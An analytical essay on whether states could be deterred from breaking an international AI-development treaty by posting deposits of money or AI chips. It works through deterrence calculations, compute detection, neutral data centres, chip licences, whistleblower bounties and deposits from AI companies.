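A $200 billion deposit is of the same order as the Russian assets frozen at Euroclear. If an honest state could have earned 4 per cent on the money elsewhere, locking it up costs the state about $8 billion a year. The state also expects to lose $2 billion a year to mistaken forfeitures, so it will join only if the agreement is worth more than about $10 billion a year to it.

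If detection cancels the gain, the deposit falls to about $102 billion, and the agreement has to be worth only about $5 billion a year.

The table shows the deposit needed to deter cheating, for different gains from cheating and chances of forfeiture. It assumes that the agreement is worth $20 billion a year to an honest state, which would then post at most $400 billion. The deposits in bold exceed that limit, so an honest state would refuse to post them.

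| Chance that a cheat forfeits | $100 billion gain, kept | $100 billion gain, cancelled | $1 trillion gain, kept | $1 trillion gain, cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $112 billion | $11 billion | **$1.1 trillion** | $112 billion |
| 50% | $204 billion | $102 billion | **$2.0 trillion** | **$1.0 trillion** |
| 20% | **$526 billion** | **$421 billion** | **$5.3 trillion** | **$4.2 trillion** |
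| 5% | **$2.5 trillion** | **$2.4 trillion** | **$25 trillion** | **$24 trillion** |

If the cheat keeps a gain of $100 billion, a deposit is workable only if the chance of forfeiture is at least 26 per cent. If the gain kept is $1 trillion, no deposit is workable, even if detection is certain.

The $400 billion limit can rise. A government that thinks it could gain a trillion dollars by cheating probably also sees great danger in its rivals' cheating, so it should value the agreement more highly. At a 50 per cent chance of forfeiture, the agreement has to be worth about a tenth of the gain each year, whatever the gain is. But a state that wanted to post a $2 trillion deposit would still have to raise the money.

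The chance of forfeiture may well be low. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts supports about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for comparing AI hardware. Running at half their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than two and a half days, 1,000 in just over three weeks, and 16 in four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor any group of more than 16 H100s.

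Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it traced most of them to an owner. Epoch AI was looking for large sites and using public sources, so intelligence agencies with inspectors and informants should do better. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, which will make a dangerous project easier to hide.

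### When the prize is winning the race

The gain from cheating may not be a sum of money at all. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, a report on governing AI through its hardware, model two powers that have agreed to limit AI. The only penalty for cheating is that the other side abandons the agreement and both start to race. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each power, and let winning the race be worth U. Losing is worth nothing. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability d. If it doesn't, the first to cheat wins with probability w. Cheating then pays if

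U(1 − d)w > 1.

Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable value for U and 0.1 for d. With those values, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning is above 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2 instead, the threshold falls to 56 per cent.

Their model has no deposit, but one is easy to add. Cheating is always detected in the model, so a state that cheats would always lose its deposit. To deter cheating, the deposit must be worth at least U(1 − d)w − 1, as a share of everything the state gets from the agreement. With d at 0.1, that is 1.25 per cent if U is 1.5 and the chance of winning, w, is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if U is 2 and w is 80 per cent. For a state that valued its position under the agreement at $100 trillion, the deposits would be $1.25 trillion and $44 trillion.

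A deposit can deter a state from cheating if the state is otherwise nearly indifferent between cheating and complying. Even then, the deposit would have to be enormous, and a state that expected to win the AI race might also expect to recover it.

### Chips that stay in use

Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to deposit AI chips. The United States would keep many chips in a country where it had little control, and would use them over a network to train or run AI. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. Since the owner can still use the chips, the escrow never has to end, which avoids the problem of a return date.

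*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement, a "neutral data centre" in a country not closely allied with either side. Both sides would inspect the building, and nothing would normally enter or leave without the consent of both. Its main purpose would be to test whether sensitive AI systems obeyed the rules without revealing them to a rival. But states that also ran ordinary AI work there would lose the chips used for it if they left the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move chips into neutral territory gradually and in lockstep, which resembles Schelling's advice to split a large exchange into many small ones.

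Chips have two advantages over money. First, they cost less to deposit, because the owner can still use them remotely and loses only through the inconvenience and risk of doing so. If that loss came to 1 per cent of the chips' value a year, compared with 4 per cent for idle money, an honest state would accept a $204 billion deposit in return for an agreement worth about $4 billion a year. Second, a cheat would enter the race with fewer chips. In Aarne and Petrie's model, with U at 2, if losing the chips cut a cheat's chance of winning from 80 to 55 per cent, cheating would no longer be worthwhile, even before counting the cost of the chips.

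Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, a deposit of $204 billion would be 6.5 million chips, nearly a third of all those that Epoch AI counted. They would need about 6.5 gigawatts of electricity, the output of six or seven large nuclear reactors. Few neutral countries could supply that much, so the depositor would have to spread the chips across several host countries.

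Each host would have reason to misbehave because chips, unlike Williamson's ideal hostage, are valuable to anyone who has them. Harack and colleagues accept that a host can always take a site by force. They expect neutral data centres to give their hosts little if any power, but they are thinking mainly of facilities for verification. A country holding tens of billions of dollars' worth of another state's chips could threaten to shut them down during a trade dispute. Using several hosts reduces each one's leverage, and locks that disabled seized chips would make them not worth stealing.

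When two powers compete over AI, each benefits if the other loses its chips. Each would therefore have a motive to invent a breach or put pressure on the host. Locks wouldn't remove that motive, and neither would destroying the chips, which is the equivalent of burning a bond.

The host could also spy on the depositor's AI models, which would run in a building on foreign soil. Harack and colleagues report that the security problems of such a facility have no publicly known robust solution. A cautious government would keep its most valuable models at home, and would then have less to lose if the host seized the chips.

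Chips also lose value as better ones appear. If they lost 30 per cent a year, a $204 billion deposit would be worth $70 billion after three years. To maintain its value, the depositor would have to send about $61 billion of new chips every year, and a state that stopped would repeat Iran's breach. The treaty could require a state that delivered late to forfeit some of the chips it already had abroad. But powerful AI would need chips to run on, so a deposit of chips might keep its importance better than one of dollars in a world that AI had made rich.

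None of this prevents a state from cheating with chips it has not deposited. It could use its deposited chips for permitted work and secretly train a forbidden model on 10,000 others at home. The deposit would deter this only if somebody was likely to find the hidden site.

Harack and colleagues also describe a way to achieve much of the same effect without a host country. Chips would stay in their owner's country but need regular licences to keep working, and other members of the agreement would stop issuing them after a breach. This is cheaper than building data centres abroad, and the owner can keep its models on its own soil. But rivals could withhold licences in any quarrel, and if every licence needs several states' approval, each of them has a veto. A determined state might also find a way around the locks, since it would have physical possession of the chips.

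### What draft agreements rely on instead

The enforcement articles in Scher and colleagues' draft do not include a deposit. A state accused of a breach has five days to explain itself. If the matter goes further, an Executive Council can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include cyber-attacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Any member can take protective action on credible evidence, and the Council reviews it afterwards.

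A state that withdraws must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Because the chips are on the state's own territory, this rule works as forfeiture only if other states are ready to use force. The draft's commentary mentions licences, mutual kill switches, and moving important AI infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate it if its owner withdrew. Scher and colleagues left all three out of the treaty text because they wanted to keep the deterrents minimal.

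If a deposit were added, someone would need the power to order its forfeiture. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and takes such decisions by consensus. Each could therefore block the forfeiture of its own deposit, whereas in the euro area an accused government can't vote on its own case. Each could also block a special inspection of a suspected site.

Finke finds two approaches to enforcement in the literature. In one, violations lead to sanctions or referral to the United Nations Security Council, as under most treaties. In the other, states hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt a violator by withholding them. Finke expects that without such keys, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Losing a deposit of money would be a more certain penalty than sanctions but, unlike withholding keys, it couldn't stop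 the violation.

Patell and Guest point to one penalty that did not need a vote. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Russia and China, either of which could have vetoed new sanctions.

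A deposit could follow the same rule and be forfeited after a complaint unless a council voted to stop the forfeiture. That would make it harder for a guilty state's friends to protect it, but it would also help a rival that made a false complaint. If the honest state's chance of forfeiture rose from 1 to 20 per cent, the $204 billion deposit would have to rise to $333 billion, and an honest state would join only if the agreement was worth at least $80 billion a year.

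### Paying people who report violations

Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global*, a page on an advocacy website, proposes that AI developers who break safety rules owe large fines to whoever reports them. Developers would carry insurance to cover the fines. Countries could adopt the system through a worldwide treaty or a coalition of willing countries. A single power such as the United States could also apply it to foreigners who do business with its citizens.

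Bounties suit this problem because the best checkers are insiders. An engineer on a secret project already knows about it, so the bounty doesn't have to fund years of searches that find nothing, which largely avoids the verifier's dilemma. It must still be large enough to compensate the engineer for the danger of speaking out. If the engineer values the loss of career, home and safety at $20 million and expects an 80 per cent chance of payment, the bounty must be more than $25 million.

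The proposal is aimed at developers, but a government running its own secret project would not fine itself, and a foreign court might be unable to collect a fine from it. A deposit held abroad would solve that. If the deposit were 1 per cent of $204 billion, or about $2 billion, it would be enough to reward dozens of informants.

Large rewards also attract false reports. An insider might forge evidence, or arrange a violation in order to report it, so the treaty should pay only after inspectors independently confirm the breach. Insurance is another weak point. Extinction Bounties expects insurers to charge companies more if they evade safety rules, but Shavell's objection to insurance applies if insurers can't see what their clients are doing.

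Scher and colleagues' draft protects informants from retaliation and offers them asylum, but does not pay them. They warn in their commentary that governments may see rewards as paying citizens to betray their own country. That objection would be strongest in the countries whose secret projects are hardest to detect by other means.

### Deposits from AI companies

A government could also take deposits from the companies under its authority. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) suggest that an AI company could pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. They mention this briefly in a paper mainly about energy use, and take the idea from bottle deposits. A year after a bottle deposit scheme began in Michigan, consumers there were returning 95 per cent of bottles.

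Deposits are easier to use with companies than with states, because a company can't send an army to recover its money and can appeal to a court if the regulator forfeits the deposit unfairly. But people could argue for years about whether a model caused a safety problem, which is harder to establish than whether a shopper returned a bottle. A regulator would find it easier to forfeit deposits for specific acts, such as skipping a required test. If skipping the test saved $50 million, and the odds were the same as in the $204 billion example, the deposit would have to be about $102 million.

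The largest AI companies could easily afford a $102 million deposit, and a regulator could probably collect a fine from them without one. Small companies are the least able to pay for the harm they cause, but they are also the least able to post the deposit. A deposit would make most sense for a medium-sized company that could raise the money now but might be bankrupt by the time a fine fell due. It would do nothing about a government that ran its own project or encouraged a company to break the rules.

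### The case for and against a state's deposit

The best argument for a deposit is that states agree on the penalty before anyone has cheated. A neutral holder already has the assets, and the offender knows what it will lose. Sanctions require governments to agree after a breach, when each is thinking about its own trade with the offender, and military strikes could start a war.

This matters most for small breaches. Nobody would believe a threat to bomb a country for declaring 500 chips one month late, and even sanctions would seem excessive. A treaty could instead require the state to forfeit part of its deposit, with larger forfeits for more serious breaches. If hiding a small cluster was worth $1 billion to a state, and it kept that gain even when caught, forfeiting about $2 billion would deter it at the same odds as before. The EU's record supports modest penalties, since it has collected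 millions for false statistics and nothing for excessive deficits.

A deposit might also reveal intentions. In the $204 billion example, a state planning to cheat expects to lose $102 billion of its deposit, while an honest state expects to lose $2 billion. Willingness to post the deposit is therefore some evidence of honesty. This evidence is weakest when the prize for cheating is very large, because a cheat would then post the deposit anyway. Refusal doesn't prove bad intentions, because an honest state may fear that the custodian will seize its assets.

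A deposit is least useful against the most serious breach, one that a state expects to give it a lasting advantage over every rival. Losing $204 billion would not deter such a state, which might hope to take the money back. A state may also treat a penalty of known size as a fee for breaking the treaty. Its finance ministry can budget for $204 billion, but not for sanctions of unknown length or an attack on its data centres. Supporters can answer that a deposit needn't replace those threats, and that the treaty could state that forfeiting the deposit doesn't buy the right to continue the breach.

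A harder objection to answer is that a deposit needs inspectors who find hidden chips, a referee that the accused can't block and a custodian that neither side can pressure. Such inspectors and a referee would make almost any penalty work better, and two rivals that could agree on them might prefer licences, which can stop an offender's chips from working and don't tie up $204 billion. If they couldn't agree, they would have no reliable way to decide when a deposit was forfeit. A deposit also does nothing to bring in states that stay out of the agreement.
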